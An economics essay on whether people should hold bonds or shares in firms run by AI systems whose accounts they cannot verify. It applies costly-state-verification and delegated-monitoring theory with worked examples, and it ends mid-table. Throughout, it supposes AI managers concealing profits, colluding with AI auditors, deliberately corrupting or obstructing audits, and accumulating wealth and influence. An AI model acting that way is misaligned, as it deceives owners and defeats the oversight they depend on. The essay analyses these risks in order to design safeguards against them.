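# Bonds or Shares in AI-Run Firms: Fixed and Residual Claims for Owners Who Cannot Check the Accounts

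## What are fixed and residual claims, and who holds them on AI firms today?

A financial claim on a firm is a right to receive part of what the firm earns. A fixed claim, such as a bond, bank loan or fixed rent, gives its holder a set payment that does not depend on the firm's results unless the firm fails to pay. A residual claim, or equity, such as a company share, gives its holder part of what remains after the firm has paid all its fixed claims, and usually votes as well.

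The difference between fixed and residual claims matters to anyone who cannot check the accounts. A landlord who takes half the crop has to find out how good the harvest was or trust the farmer, while one who takes a fixed rent does not. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make the operating decisions and produce the accounts, and humans are at most owners or lenders. If AI systems come to run firms and also replace most paid work, much of humanity might live largely off claims on these firms. People would then have to choose between bonds and shares without being able to check what the firms earn.

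### One firm and two outsiders

Suppose a firm earns 100 in an ordinary year, after running costs, and owes a lender 50. An outside shareholder has a right to half the profit left after the lender is paid, and the manager owns the other half. The lender gets 50 and the shareholder gets 25.

If earnings double to 200, the lender still gets 50 and the shareholder gets 75. If earnings fall to 60, the lender gets 50 and the shareholder 5. At 40 the firm cannot pay what it owes, which is a default: a failure to make a promised payment in full and on time. The lender then takes all 40 and the shareholder gets nothing. This order of payment is a matter of seniority. A firm must satisfy senior claims before junior ones, and shareholders stand at the back of the queue. (Lenders can also rank ahead of one another, so a bond is only as safe as its place in the line.)

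Now suppose the firm earns 100, but the manager reports 70 and pockets 30. The lender still gets 50. Reported profit is only 20, so the shareholder gets 10 instead of the 25 due under honest accounts. The hidden share, meaning the fraction of true profit that a manager conceals or diverts from the owners, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

| Year | True earnings | Reported earnings | Lender | Outside shareholder | Manager |
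|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Boom | 200 | 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Poor | 60 | 60 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Default | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary, 60% of profit hidden | 100 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Boom, 60% of profit hidden | 200 | 110 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

More generally, if true earnings X are at least the debt D and the manager pays the debt, the lender receives D. The shareholder receives s(1 − h)(X − D), where s is the shareholder's fraction of the profit and h is the hidden share. The lender's payment does not depend on h, so the manager could conceal the entire profit and the lender would still collect 50.

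But the lender's payment doesn't depend on earnings either, so it stays at 50 as the firm grows. With 60% of the profit hidden, the shareholder in this example gets 0.2 × (X − 50), which exceeds the lender's 50 once the firm earns more than 300. So a shareholder whom the manager robs every year can still end up ahead of the lender if the firm grows enough. The choice between bonds and shares depends largely on how large h is likely to be and how fast X is likely to grow.

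The manager could also go further and report earnings of 40 when the firm has made 100. Whether this works depends on control rights, the rights to decide what a firm does or who runs it. While the firm is paying its debts, shareholders normally exercise these rights by electing directors. Lenders have few of them until a default, when they can typically seize assets or force the firm into bankruptcy. The prospect of losing the firm stops a manager who has 100 from claiming to be unable to pay, so a lender who could not carry out that threat would depend largely on the manager's willingness to pay.

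A shareholder has a reason to inspect the firm's books every year, but a lender has one only when a payment fails to arrive. Inspection is expensive, and the amount an outsider must spend to learn the firm's true earnings is called the verification cost. Contract theorists have used the difference in when shareholders and lenders need to inspect to derive debt as the best contract when checking is costly.

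### Why AI-run firms might be hard to audit

Economists analyse delegation as a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an owner, relies on an agent, such as a manager, whose aims differ from the principal's and whom the principal cannot fully watch. An agency rent is what the agent gains from this beyond the minimum needed to secure its services. The manager's secret 30 is a crude example. In the standard models, rents tend to rise as the task gets more complex and opaque, and to fall when several agents compete for the job.

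There are reasons to expect AI to make firms more opaque. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. They expect AI labour to be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". They also expect firms that insist on human oversight to be at a competitive disadvantage, because waiting for approval will slow them down. The point about competition seems more troubling, because even if an owner were willing to pay for a slower firm that people can oversee, that firm would have to survive against faster ones.

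Still, this is an argument rather than a measurement, and it mostly concerns oversight of a firm's decisions, not its accounts. A firm's operations could be incomprehensible even if anyone could read its bank balance.

Auditors can check a human manager's own accounts against evidence the manager does not control, such as bank confirmations, suppliers' invoices, a stock count or reports from disgruntled employees. In an AI-run firm, the same systems might produce the ledger, the invoices and all the internal correspondence, which would make the accounts harder to check. If the suppliers are AI-run too, even the outside evidence might come from copies of the same model. This is an inference from what audits rely on, and nobody has shown that it would happen.

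AI could also make checking much cheaper. An AI auditor could read every transaction, whereas human auditors usually sample them, and an owner could hire several AI auditors from different developers and compare their findings. Competition might also help, because an AI system can be copied quickly, while training a second human manager takes years. Owners could auction the job among near-identical AI candidates and choose the one that demands the smallest rent.

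Outsiders would have to trust the AI auditor, and those who cannot tell whether the AI manager is honest may be no better able to judge the auditor or to notice the two colluding. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both singly and when many interact. This is some evidence against assuming that reliable AI auditors will become available, though it does not settle whether verification costs will rise or fall. If those costs fall far enough, the main argument for preferring bonds will no longer hold.

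The economist Robin Hanson has objected that some accounts of AI risk need agency rents far bigger than anything in the principal-agent literature. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose scenario Hanson had in mind, replied that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems that keep a moderate surplus could accumulate wealth, and eventually influence, even while humans also get richer in absolute terms. On this view, a hidden share of 10% might be tolerable as a loss of income but worrying as a transfer of power. A fixed claim doesn't prevent that transfer, since it openly leaves the whole surplus with whoever holds the residual.

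The theory also has limits here because most principal-agent models assume that the principal understands the situation at least as well as the agent, and that courts can enforce the contract. Few models have a principal who is less capable than the agent, and results often change when the assumptions do. So the literature suggests that rents grow with opacity, but it gives no figure for the hidden share in an AI-run firm.

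### Who holds what in late 2026

The leading AI companies are not AI-run firms in this sense, because people still run them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, names Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president. But members of the public already hold both fixed and residual claims on the AI industry.

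On the equity side, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion; the shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). These figures imply that the offering covered between 5 and 6% of the company, and that the retail allocation covered about 1% of the company.

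Public investors in Anthropic bought a share of the profits with very little control. Their Class A shares carry one vote each, but together never more than 49.9% of the general vote. A single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1% and no right to any profit. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect a majority of the board, and it also has no economic rights. Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A but almost no votes, and they belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A shareholders will usually have no influence on the result of a stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

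Shareholders are paid last, and votes are supposed to be part of what they get in return, yet investors have often done well with few votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with more than one class of share outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. Some of this may be selection, since the founders of the most promising companies are best able to negotiate for extra votes. These companies also had human managers and outside auditors, so the comparison provides some evidence about weak voting rights but not much about accounts that nobody can check.

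The public's fixed claims are mostly on the hyperscalers, the large cloud companies building data centres for AI. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects their AI-related bond issues to exceed $305 billion in 2026. That would be more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bond issuance. Quartz identifies the main buyers as insurers that underwrite annuities, pension funds and foreign institutions, particularly in Asia.

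Many savers therefore have some exposure to these bonds without having chosen it. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have grown from 2.67% of the Bloomberg US Corporate Index at the end of 2024 to 4.85% now. Funds that track such an index automatically buy more of a company's debt as the company borrows more, even though heavier borrowing is normally a reason for lenders to be cautious. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's rating to one notch above speculative grade.

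These lenders also face opaque accounts, even though humans run the firms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes "shadow borrowing", in which a separate vehicle borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler leases it. The lease payments service the debt, but most of that debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion, and warns that such arrangements make it harder to judge whether the companies could meet their future liabilities. For a bondholder, knowing how many others the firm has promised to pay, and whether they are paid first, matters much more than knowing this year's exact profit.

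### What people have proposed for the public

Plans for sharing AI wealth more widely have multiplied in 2026. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main ones. They take AGI (artificial general intelligence) to include full robotics. Under universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and under universal basic services, it provides necessities free. A sovereign wealth fund owns capital on the public's behalf and distributes the dividends. Universal basic capital gives each citizen assets, such as shares in AI firms or an index fund.

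Trammell and Ho rank most of these options by how much control people get over the capital itself. Private philanthropy gives none, basic income gives a little (through voting and taxation), sovereign funds give more, and universal capital gives more still. A deliberately extreme variant, in which citizens could physically switch off the machines they own, gives the most. The ranking matters because basic income might leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed their labour. Trammell and Ho take this worry seriously but note that rich countries already support many people who do not work, above all the elderly.

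The scheme deals with equity and transfers, and mentions bonds only once, among the things people might buy with their basic income. That makes sense because it ranks claims by control, and bondholders have little control until something goes wrong. Bonds would rank high in a ranking by how little the holder needs to know about the firm.

Unlike a fixed claim on a firm, basic income is a promise from the state, which a legislature can cut, and it gives nobody a right to seize a firm's assets. If the state funds the payments by taxing profits, its revenue depends on what firms report, so it has the same problem checking the accounts as an outside shareholder. A sovereign fund may be better placed to check them. Trammell and Ho suggest that managing capital may be cheaper in bulk, and the same should hold for auditing it, because one large fund can pay for an inspection that millions of small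 shareholders could not each afford.

Politicians and executives have mostly settled on equity. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which he estimates would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article from Sanders's Senate office, notes that OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund and Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, while Elon Musk prefers federal cheques. In the op-ed *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, Scott Stanford objects that the current proposals for a public stake all end with the government holding equity.

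Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has come closest to giving a reason for preferring shares to fixed payments. He earlier proposed an "American Equity Fund", which would tax highly valued companies each year in shares worth 2.5% of their market value and use the proceeds for regular minimum payments. He has since moved away from basic income and, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, now wants people to own a share in something that will "compound and get more valuable over time". The newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks quotes him as saying that a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we're really going to need". His argument is based on growth and depends on owners being able to find out what they own a share of.

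Nobody appears to have proposed giving the public bonds in AI firms, or any other fixed claim on them. Any case for doing so must therefore be inferred, mostly from work in contract theory, economic history and asset pricing that is not about AI-run firms.

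## Why can costly checking make a fixed payment the best contract?

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why bonds and loans, with their fixed payments, are so common. Lacker, in *Why Is There Debt?*, shows the difficulty with two farmers. One lends wheat in the spring to the other, who will repay it from an uncertain autumn harvest. If both farmers can see the harvest, they will usually do better to let the repayment rise and fall with it, because they then share the risk of a bad year. A fixed repayment is best only if the borrower is indifferent to risk and the lender is not. Lacker considers this implausible, because borrowers probably face more risk than lenders do. So if everyone could see a firm's earnings, its investors should generally want something closer to a share.

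Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studies contracts when only the manager sees the earnings and an outsider must pay to learn them. Gale and Hellwig's *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985) applies this theory, known as costly state verification, to a firm that borrows to invest, and shows that the best contract in its model is the standard debt contract. Under that contract, the manager owes a fixed payment, and the investor audits the firm and takes everything available only if the manager fails to make it.

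### The set-up

An investor and a manager agree on a contract before either knows what the firm will earn, although both know the odds. The firm then earns X, which only the manager sees. The manager reports a figure, and the contract determines whether that figure leads to an audit and how much the manager pays the investor. The manager keeps the rest. An audit costs the investor a set amount, c. (In Townsend's version the manager bears this cost, but that makes little difference because the two can adjust the payment to compensate.)

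In its simplest form, the result depends on four assumptions:

- Both parties are risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average return and not about how much it varies.
- A given report leads to an audit either always or never, so there are no spot checks.
- The investor cannot back out of an audit that the contract calls for.
- An audit always reveals the true earnings.

Townsend's model allows for a manager who dislikes risk. The payment is still fixed when earnings are high. If the investor is risk neutral and each audit has a fixed cost, the manager keeps a constant amount in bad years as a kind of insurance. The investor takes all the earnings in those years only if the manager is also risk neutral.

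### Deriving the debt contract

Suppose that neither a report of 120 nor a report of 150 leads to an audit, and that the contract requires a payment of 50 after the first and 70 after the second. A manager whose firm earns 150 will report 120, pay 50 and keep the other 20, and the investor cannot find out. In general, the manager will choose whichever unaudited report requires the smallest payment. The contract might as well require that amount every time, so the payment without an audit has to be a constant, D.

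The investor can't use audits to collect more than D either. Suppose D is 50, but earnings of 150 lead to an audit and a payment of 90. A manager with 150 would report a figure that avoids the audit, and pay 50. An audit that ends with a payment of exactly D wastes money, because the manager would have paid D without it. An audit is therefore useful only when it lets the manager pay less than D.

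Here the investor uses audits to test whether a manager who claims to be short of money is telling the truth. The investor never investigates a year in which the manager pays in full, however large the profit might have been. This may seem backwards, since people usually think of audits as a way to catch hidden profits.

A manager who has less than D can't pay it, so the contract must call for an audit whenever X is below D. It could also call for audits at some higher levels of earnings, or let the manager keep some of the money after an audit, but a comparison with a debt contract that has the same D shows why it should do neither. Under a contract with either feature, the manager never pays more than D or more than X. Under the debt contract, the manager pays D whenever the firm has it and otherwise hands over all of X, so the investor collects at least as much at every level of earnings.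 The debt contract also needs no more audits, since it calls for them only when X is below D, where any contract must.

The debt contract therefore gives the investor at least as much as the alternative. If this is more than the investor requires, the investor and the firm can agree on a lower D. The firm will then fall short less often, so the investor will pay for fewer audits. *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts* (Attar and Campioni) breaks Gale and Hellwig's proof into similar steps, and *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* (Villamil, 2005) sketches the comparison of audit costs.

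The investor's average return from debt is E[min(X, D)] − c × P(X < D), where E is the average and P is the probability. The best contract is debt with the smallest D that makes this return equal to what the investor needs.

Townsend pointed out that the same mathematics can explain why insurance policies have deductibles, which leave policyholders to bear small losses that would cost too much to verify. Townsend also offered the result as a simple theory of closely held companies, where outside shareholders have to verify the profits that insiders report. It was not meant to explain how every corporation finances itself.

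### A firm that earns between 0 and 200

Suppose a firm's earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200, so they average 100. An audit costs 10, and the investor will fund the firm only if they expect to receive an average of at least 60 after audit costs.

A debt contract then needs a face value (the promised payment, D) of 80. In 60% of years the firm earns at least 80 and pays in full, which adds 48 to the investor's average. In the other 40% it earns 40 on average and the investor takes all of it, which adds 16. So the investor collects an average of 64, spends 4 on audits and has 60 left.

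It might seem kinder, and not much more expensive, to let the manager keep half the earnings after a default. But the face value would have to rise to 120 to make up for the lost money. The firm would then default in 60% of years, and audits would cost 6 on average. (A manager with more than 120 couldn't exploit this leniency by claiming to be short of money, because the audit would show that the firm could pay in full.)

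An investor who wants a share of true earnings has to audit every year. This costs 10, so the investor needs a 70% share to have 60 left after paying for the audit. If the investor never audits, the manager keeps X − 0.7Z, where X is true earnings and Z is reported earnings, and does best by reporting zero. *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) rejects simple profit-sharing contracts for the same reason.

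| Contract | Years with an audit | Average audit cost | Investor's average, after audits | Manager's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt with a face value of 80 | 40% | 4 | 60 | 36 |
| Face value of 120, manager keeps half after a default | 60% | 6 | 60 | 34 |
| 70% share, always audited | 100% | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| 70% share, never audited | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The zero in the last row is extreme because the model lets the manager hide earnings at no cost. Lacker notes that boards, accounting standards and outside auditors all limit what real managers can divert, and shareholders in ordinary companies do get paid. In the model, the hidden share is 100% for anyone who doesn't audit, but in practice it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

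The investor gets 60 from either debt or audited equity, so the manager keeps all of the 6 that debt saves in audit costs. In the model, investors compete to fund the firm and accept the lowest return that satisfies them. An investor with more bargaining power could take the saving instead. A face value of about 90 would leave the manager with 30, the same as under equity, and give the investor about 65.5. The theory identifies the contract that wastes the least on checking, but whether humans or the AI-run firm would benefit depends on who has more bargaining power.

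The saving also depends heavily on the cost of an audit. If an audit cost 1 instead of 10, debt would save only about 0.6 compared with always-audited equity, which is less than 1% of the firm's average earnings. Almost any other consideration, such as a share in growth, could outweigh that. If AI auditors make checking cheap, this argument for bonds will still be valid but won't matter much.

### When checking costs too much

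If the cost of an audit rises to 60, the investor can no longer get 60 on average from any of these contracts, although the firm still earns 100. Debt yields at most 49, with a face value of 140, and always-audited equity yields at most 40, when the investor takes all the earnings.

The investor's average return from debt, after audit costs, has a maximum because a higher face value leads to more defaults. At a face value of 140, the firm can pay in full 30% of the time, so promising 1 more brings in an extra 0.3 on average. But it also makes a default half a percentage point more likely, which adds 0.3 to the average audit bill. Above 140, raising the face value adds more to the audit bill than it brings in.

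| Cost of an audit | Most that debt can yield | Face value that achieves it | Most that always-audited equity can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.25 | 190 | 90 |
| 60 | 49 | 140 | 40 |
| 100 | 25 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 6.25 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | none | 0 |

Debt's advantage over equity grows from 0.25 to 25 as the cost of an audit rises from 10 to 100. It then shrinks, and when an audit costs 200, neither debt nor equity yields anything. So debt has its greatest advantage when audits are expensive but still affordable.

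Townsend found something similar in an example where the cost of verification is proportional to the size of an insurance payment. If verification is free, the parties always verify and share the risk fully. As the cost approaches the full value of the payment, the range of outcomes they verify and the trade between them both shrink to nothing.

Expensive checking can also keep a firm smaller than it should be. Gale and Hellwig let the size of the investment vary, and found that it falls below the efficient level whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy. The firm in the example is an extreme case, because an investor who needs 60 will refuse to fund it even though it earns 100 on average. AI-run firms that humans found very hard to check might therefore struggle to raise money from them, and might rely on their own profits or on other AI systems that could check them more cheaply.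 This is speculative, but if it happened, people would have fewer claims of either kind.

The theory supports humans holding bonds in AI-run firms only if auditing those firms is expensive but possible. If nobody could learn a firm's earnings at any price, its manager could tell bondholders that there was no money as easily as it could tell shareholders that there was no profit.

There are two exceptions. The first is a payment so low that the firm can always afford it. Lacker shows that without audits or collateral, a fixed payment cannot exceed the lowest possible earnings, which are zero in this example. If everyone knew that the firm would always earn at least 30, a court could enforce a payment of 30 without seeing the accounts. The second is a penalty that doesn't require knowing the earnings, such as seizing the firm after any default, provided that the investor can carry it out.

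### Would the investor really carry out the audit?

Suppose the firm has promised 80, and the manager reports earnings of 30 and hands over all 30. If the contract works as intended, the report is true, because the manager would have gained nothing by lying. An audit would then cost the investor 10 and reveal nothing new, so the investor would rather skip it. But a manager who expects that will report 30 (or nothing) every year, so the contract keeps the manager honest only if the audit is certain.

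The theory needs a binding commitment to audit. Villamil describes debt in this model as the contract that minimises monitoring costs but is inefficient after the fact, since both sides could gain by cancelling the audit once the manager has reported. One remedy is to take the decision away from the investor. Diamond (2022), in *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, interprets Townsend's model as one in which the contract commits the parties to have a court verify the borrower's cash after a default. Bond contracts for AI-run firms could perhaps do something similar by setting aside money for an audit in advance and appointing an outside body that must carry it out after any missed payment.

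Debt may also remain the best contract when the parties are less firmly committed to its terms. In a later model by Villamil and Stefan Krasa, the parties can renegotiate and the investor chooses whether to enforce the contract. Debt is still optimal in that model because it requires the parties to reveal so little information that they have less reason to renegotiate.

The assumption that audits are truthful seems harder to defend for AI-run firms. A bondholder in the example relies on audits in 40% of years and a shareholder in all of them, so debt reduces the dependence on auditors. But it doesn't remove it, and an auditor that colluded with the manager could certify a false default. (Audits that are merely error-prone can favour debt over equity. Random audits, which Townsend showed may work better than a fixed rule, weaken the case for debt.)

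### One auditor for many investors

The firm in the example has a single investor. If the public held its bonds, it would have many, and each might have to pay for their own audit. At 10 per audit, six lenders would spend 60 on checking after every default, and twenty would spend 200. One lender could comfortably fund this firm, but it would be worthless to a group of twenty who each had to check it separately. Or each lender might leave the checking to the others, and then nobody would do it.

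In *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, Diamond (1984) analysed the obvious solution of having investors delegate the checking to one intermediary, such as a bank, that pays for it once. But savers can't see what the bank collects, so they now have to watch the bank. In his 2022 Nobel lecture, Diamond imagines the banker and the borrower agreeing to tell savers that the project did badly, and keeping the difference.

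Diamond's answer is another fixed payment. The bank promises savers a set amount, and if it pays less, it fails and the banker gets nothing. This would achieve little if the bank made only one loan, because it would fail about as often as the borrower. But if it lends to many unrelated firms, their good and bad years largely cancel out, so the bank almost always has enough to pay its savers and they almost never need to check it.

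Suppose a bank lends to many firms like the one above, with a face value of 85 per loan, and promises savers 60 per firm. After paying 10 for each audit, it has about 62.7 per firm on average. With one loan, the bank would have less than 60 in 35% of years. With 100 independent loans, the chance of falling short is roughly 19%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.3%. More generally, as the number of independent loans grows, the return the bank has to promise falls towards the return savers require (Martinez-Miera 2025, *Monitoring*). The bank also profits on each loan as long as every firm would otherwise have needed at least two investors.

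This result depends on the firms being independent. If all 1,000 firms had their good and bad years together, the bank would fall short 35% of the time, just as it would with one loan. Diamond acknowledges that something like this happened in 2008–09, when house prices fell across many countries at once. Mortgage defaults became highly correlated, and securities backed by pools of mortgages turned out to be much riskier than investors had expected. If many AI-run firms ran on copies of the same model, they might also make the same mistakes or start concealing earnings at the same time, and a bank that lent to 1,000 of them would be much less diversified than it looked.

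The intermediary also has to earn enough to have a reason to check. In Diamond's 1996 example, a borrower needs $1 million, 10,000 investors have $100 each, and monitoring the borrower costs $200. If every investor monitored, they would spend $2 million in total on a $1 million loan. Without monitoring, the borrower has to promise 31.25% interest, because the investors' only sanction is a liquidation that destroys the firm's value. A banker who monitors two such loans can reduce the rate to 18.875%. The banker expects to make $122,000 from monitoring that costs $400, because a banker with less to gain would not monitor. This rent shrinks towards zero as the number of independent loans grows.

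A sovereign wealth fund could act as an intermediary of this kind. If it could see the firms' true earnings, it could hold shares in them as well as bonds. But if citizens could not check the fund's own earnings, Diamond's reasoning suggests that the fund should owe them a fixed payment, with its managers bearing the losses if the fund fell short. Current proposals for public funds generally offer citizens a dividend that varies with returns. That works only if the fund's accounts are much easier to check than those of the firms it owns, which they might well be, particularly if humans still run the fund.

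## When does theory stop favouring a fixed payment?

The case for standard debt assumes that audits follow a fixed rule, are accurate and always go ahead when due, and that the manager can hide earnings but not change them. Allowing random audits strengthens the case for shares, but debt can become the better choice again if audits are inaccurate or the investor can back out of them.

### Random audits

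Suppose a manager who gets caught underpaying must pay the missing sum plus a fine of k times that sum. For each dollar held back, the manager gains a dollar if there is no audit and loses k dollars if there is. If the investor audits with probability p, cheating doesn't pay if pk is at least 1 − p, that is, if p is at least 1/(1 + k). With a fine of four times the missing sum, the investor needs to audit only one report in five.

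For the firm that earns anything from 0 to 200 and costs 10 to audit, random audits shrink debt's advantage over shares but don't eliminate it. A shareholder who audits one year in five spends an average of 2 a year instead of 10. That is less than the average of 4 spent by a lender who audits after every default on a debt of 80. But if the lender audits at random too, a face value of about 75 is enough, and audits cost about 0.75 a year. Debt then saves about 1.25 a year compared with shares, down from 6.

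Both figures assume that the manager can pay the fine. A manager who had 100, owed a shareholder 62 and reported nothing would face a bill of 310. If the shareholder can take no more than the firm earned, random audits save much less. The shareholder must then audit reports of zero 64% of the time and higher reports less often, at an average cost of about 4.3. A lender cannot audit at random under this limit, because a manager in default who reports honestly already hands over everything, and so has nothing to lose by lying. To make random audits work, the lender would have to let honest defaulters keep some of the money.

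Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, analysed this problem in general, with examples such as tax collection. In the best schemes, an agent who reports more wealth pays more and is less likely to be audited. Agents whose reports prove true in an audit get a rebate, so honest agents want to be audited. Border and Sobel had to cap the rebates, because otherwise the principal could keep cutting costs by promising larger rebates and auditing less often. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, also found that it is best to audit some reports at random and reward agents who told the truth. When managers dislike risk, such contracts look more like shares, since the payment varies with earnings even in fairly good years.

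Boyd and Smith (1993), in *How Good Are Standard Debt Contracts*, found that investors lose little by using standard debt instead of contracts with random audits. They calculated the best contracts with and without random audits for ten American industries, assuming that an audit costs 3.5% of a firm's assets and that about 0.7% of firms fail each year. Random audits cut the average audit bill by about half, but the bill was so small that this saved only about 0.01% of the firm's assets. The saving rose to 0.07% when they assumed that audits cost 10% of assets and that failures were three times as common. They concluded that even minor practical difficulties with random audits would make standard debt the better choice.

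The saving is small because audits are fairly cheap and defaults are rare, but AI-run firms may have more expensive audits and more frequent defaults. If an audit cost 30% of assets and 5% of firms defaulted each year, audits would cost an average of 1.5% of assets a year. Halving that would save 0.75%, which an investor might go to some trouble to get.

### Does an AI manager have anything to lose?

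A human manager who cheats can lose a house, a career or even their freedom, but an AI system may own nothing. The firm would then have to pay any fine, so part of the cost would fall on the shareholders the fine was supposed to compensate. If k is zero, the formula gives an audit probability of one, so the shareholder must again audit every year at a cost of 10, and debt regains its full advantage.

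Investors could instead fine whoever keeps the residual, such as the company that deployed the AI system. This should work about as well as fining a human if the company controls what the AI system reports, but it would do little good if the AI system were misleading the company too.

Another option is to threaten the AI system with replacement, retraining or the loss of its memory. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats an agent's continued identity, including its tenure, memory and reputation, as something a contract can offer or withhold. It also points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it.

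So far the evidence on how AI systems respond to incentives comes largely from games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played both principals and agents. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and the models' behaviour moved closer to the theoretical prediction when they deliberated for longer. In a shopping task designed by Phelps and Ranson, a model that adhered more strongly to its prior alignment could override the immediate user's preference. These experiments suggest that language models can pursue a payoff in a game, but they are weak evidence that a fine would deter an AI manager with aims of its own.

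When an agent has no money to pay fines, large rewards for honesty are an impractical substitute. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, consider a user who pays an AI provider but can't see which model the provider is running. If the user can commit to random inspections, their average cost can fall almost to zero, but only if they promise enormous payments that almost never fall due. No real user could afford those payments, and the arrangement would put off any provider with even a slight dislike of risk.

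### Inaccurate audits

Random audits depend on heavy penalties, and these are dangerous if auditors make mistakes. With a fine of four times the missing sum, an honest manager whom an auditor wrongly accused of withholding 50 would owe 250, in a firm that earns 100 on average. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, show how this can make standard debt the best contract again. (Duncan is at the University of Kent and Nolan at the University of Glasgow.)

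The borrower in their model dislikes risk and the lender does not. If audits are accurate, the best contract relies on large penalties and random audits, so no report is certain to be audited. Under this contract, the repayment varies with earnings, much as a shareholder's return does.

If audits are inaccurate, the borrower will accept only limited penalties, so the lender must audit more often to deter cheating. Frequent audits are worth paying for only after very poor results, when the borrower most needs relief. The lender therefore audits all low reports and no high ones, and the borrower makes a fixed payment after a high report. This arrangement is a standard debt contract, even though the lender could have committed to random audits.

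In Duncan and Nolan's numerical example, revenue can take ten values, and the auditor sees only some of the events that determine it. If the audit reveals nothing, the best contract is a fixed payment with no audits. If the audit can return two or three different signals, standard debt is best. As the number of signals rises towards ten, the best contract becomes more like equity. They prove the debt result only for cheap audits, and random audits may be best again if audits are expensive enough.

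This matters for AI-run firms because AI auditors might be cheap but unreliable. Saving on audits would then be a weak reason to prefer debt, but Duncan and Nolan give a different reason.

This model is hard to apply to AI-run firms for two reasons. It assumes that audit errors come from chance, but an AI manager might be able to cause them on purpose. It also depends on someone fearing wrongful penalties. If the AI manager does not, the people or companies that hold the residual claim would have to.

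### When the investor would rather not audit

An audit that only confirms an honest default wastes the investor's money, and under Border and Sobel's scheme the investor then also owes a rebate. Border and Sobel assume that the investor can commit to auditing anyway.

Suppose the investor can't see what a firm earns without an audit, which costs 10. The firm earns 100 in 80% of years and 30 in the rest, and owes the investor 80. When it earns 100, the manager can pay in full and keep 20, or claim to have only 30, hand that over and hope to keep 70. If an audit exposes the lie, the investor takes everything.

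In the stable outcome, the manager lies in about 4% of good years, and the investor audits five out of seven low reports. One low report in seven is then false. An audit that exposes a lie recovers another 70, so the average audit recovers 10, which is exactly what it costs.

The contract is still debt, but the firm sometimes defaults when it could have paid, and the investor sometimes lets it. Hvide and Leite's *Optimal Debt Contracts Under Costly Enforcement* reaches a similar result in a model where the contract cannot specify monitoring and the investor may monitor at random. Debt is the best contract, creditors are lenient and some defaults are strategic. Krasa and Villamil's model also favours debt when the investor can't commit to audits, though Duncan and Nolan point out that equity-like contracts would be better if the investor could. Debt is therefore less reliable when investors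 can't commit to checking, but shares aren't necessarily better.

Without commitment, the cost of an audit also affects how often the manager lies. In the example, if an audit costs 35, the manager lies in a quarter of good years. If it costs more than 56, it isn't worthwhile even if the manager lies in every good year, so the investor never audits and gets 30 every year.

A manager would therefore gain by making the firm expensive to audit. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, find a similar incentive in a model where a principal has a limited budget for random inspections. When agents differ only in how much they cost to inspect, the principal may spend the whole budget on those who are cheap to inspect and never inspect many of the others. Agents can then benefit by obstructing inspection.

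The standard theory takes the verification cost as given, but an AI manager that designs the firm's records could influence it. Lenders might make readable accounts a condition of the loan, although they would need a way to tell whether the firm had complied.

### Gambling with the lender's money

Costly state verification also assumes that the contract doesn't affect what the firm earns. Suppose a manager who owes 80 and owns the whole residual can choose between a sure 100 and a gamble that is equally likely to return 0 or 190.

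| Choice | Firm's average earnings | Lender's average | Manager's average |
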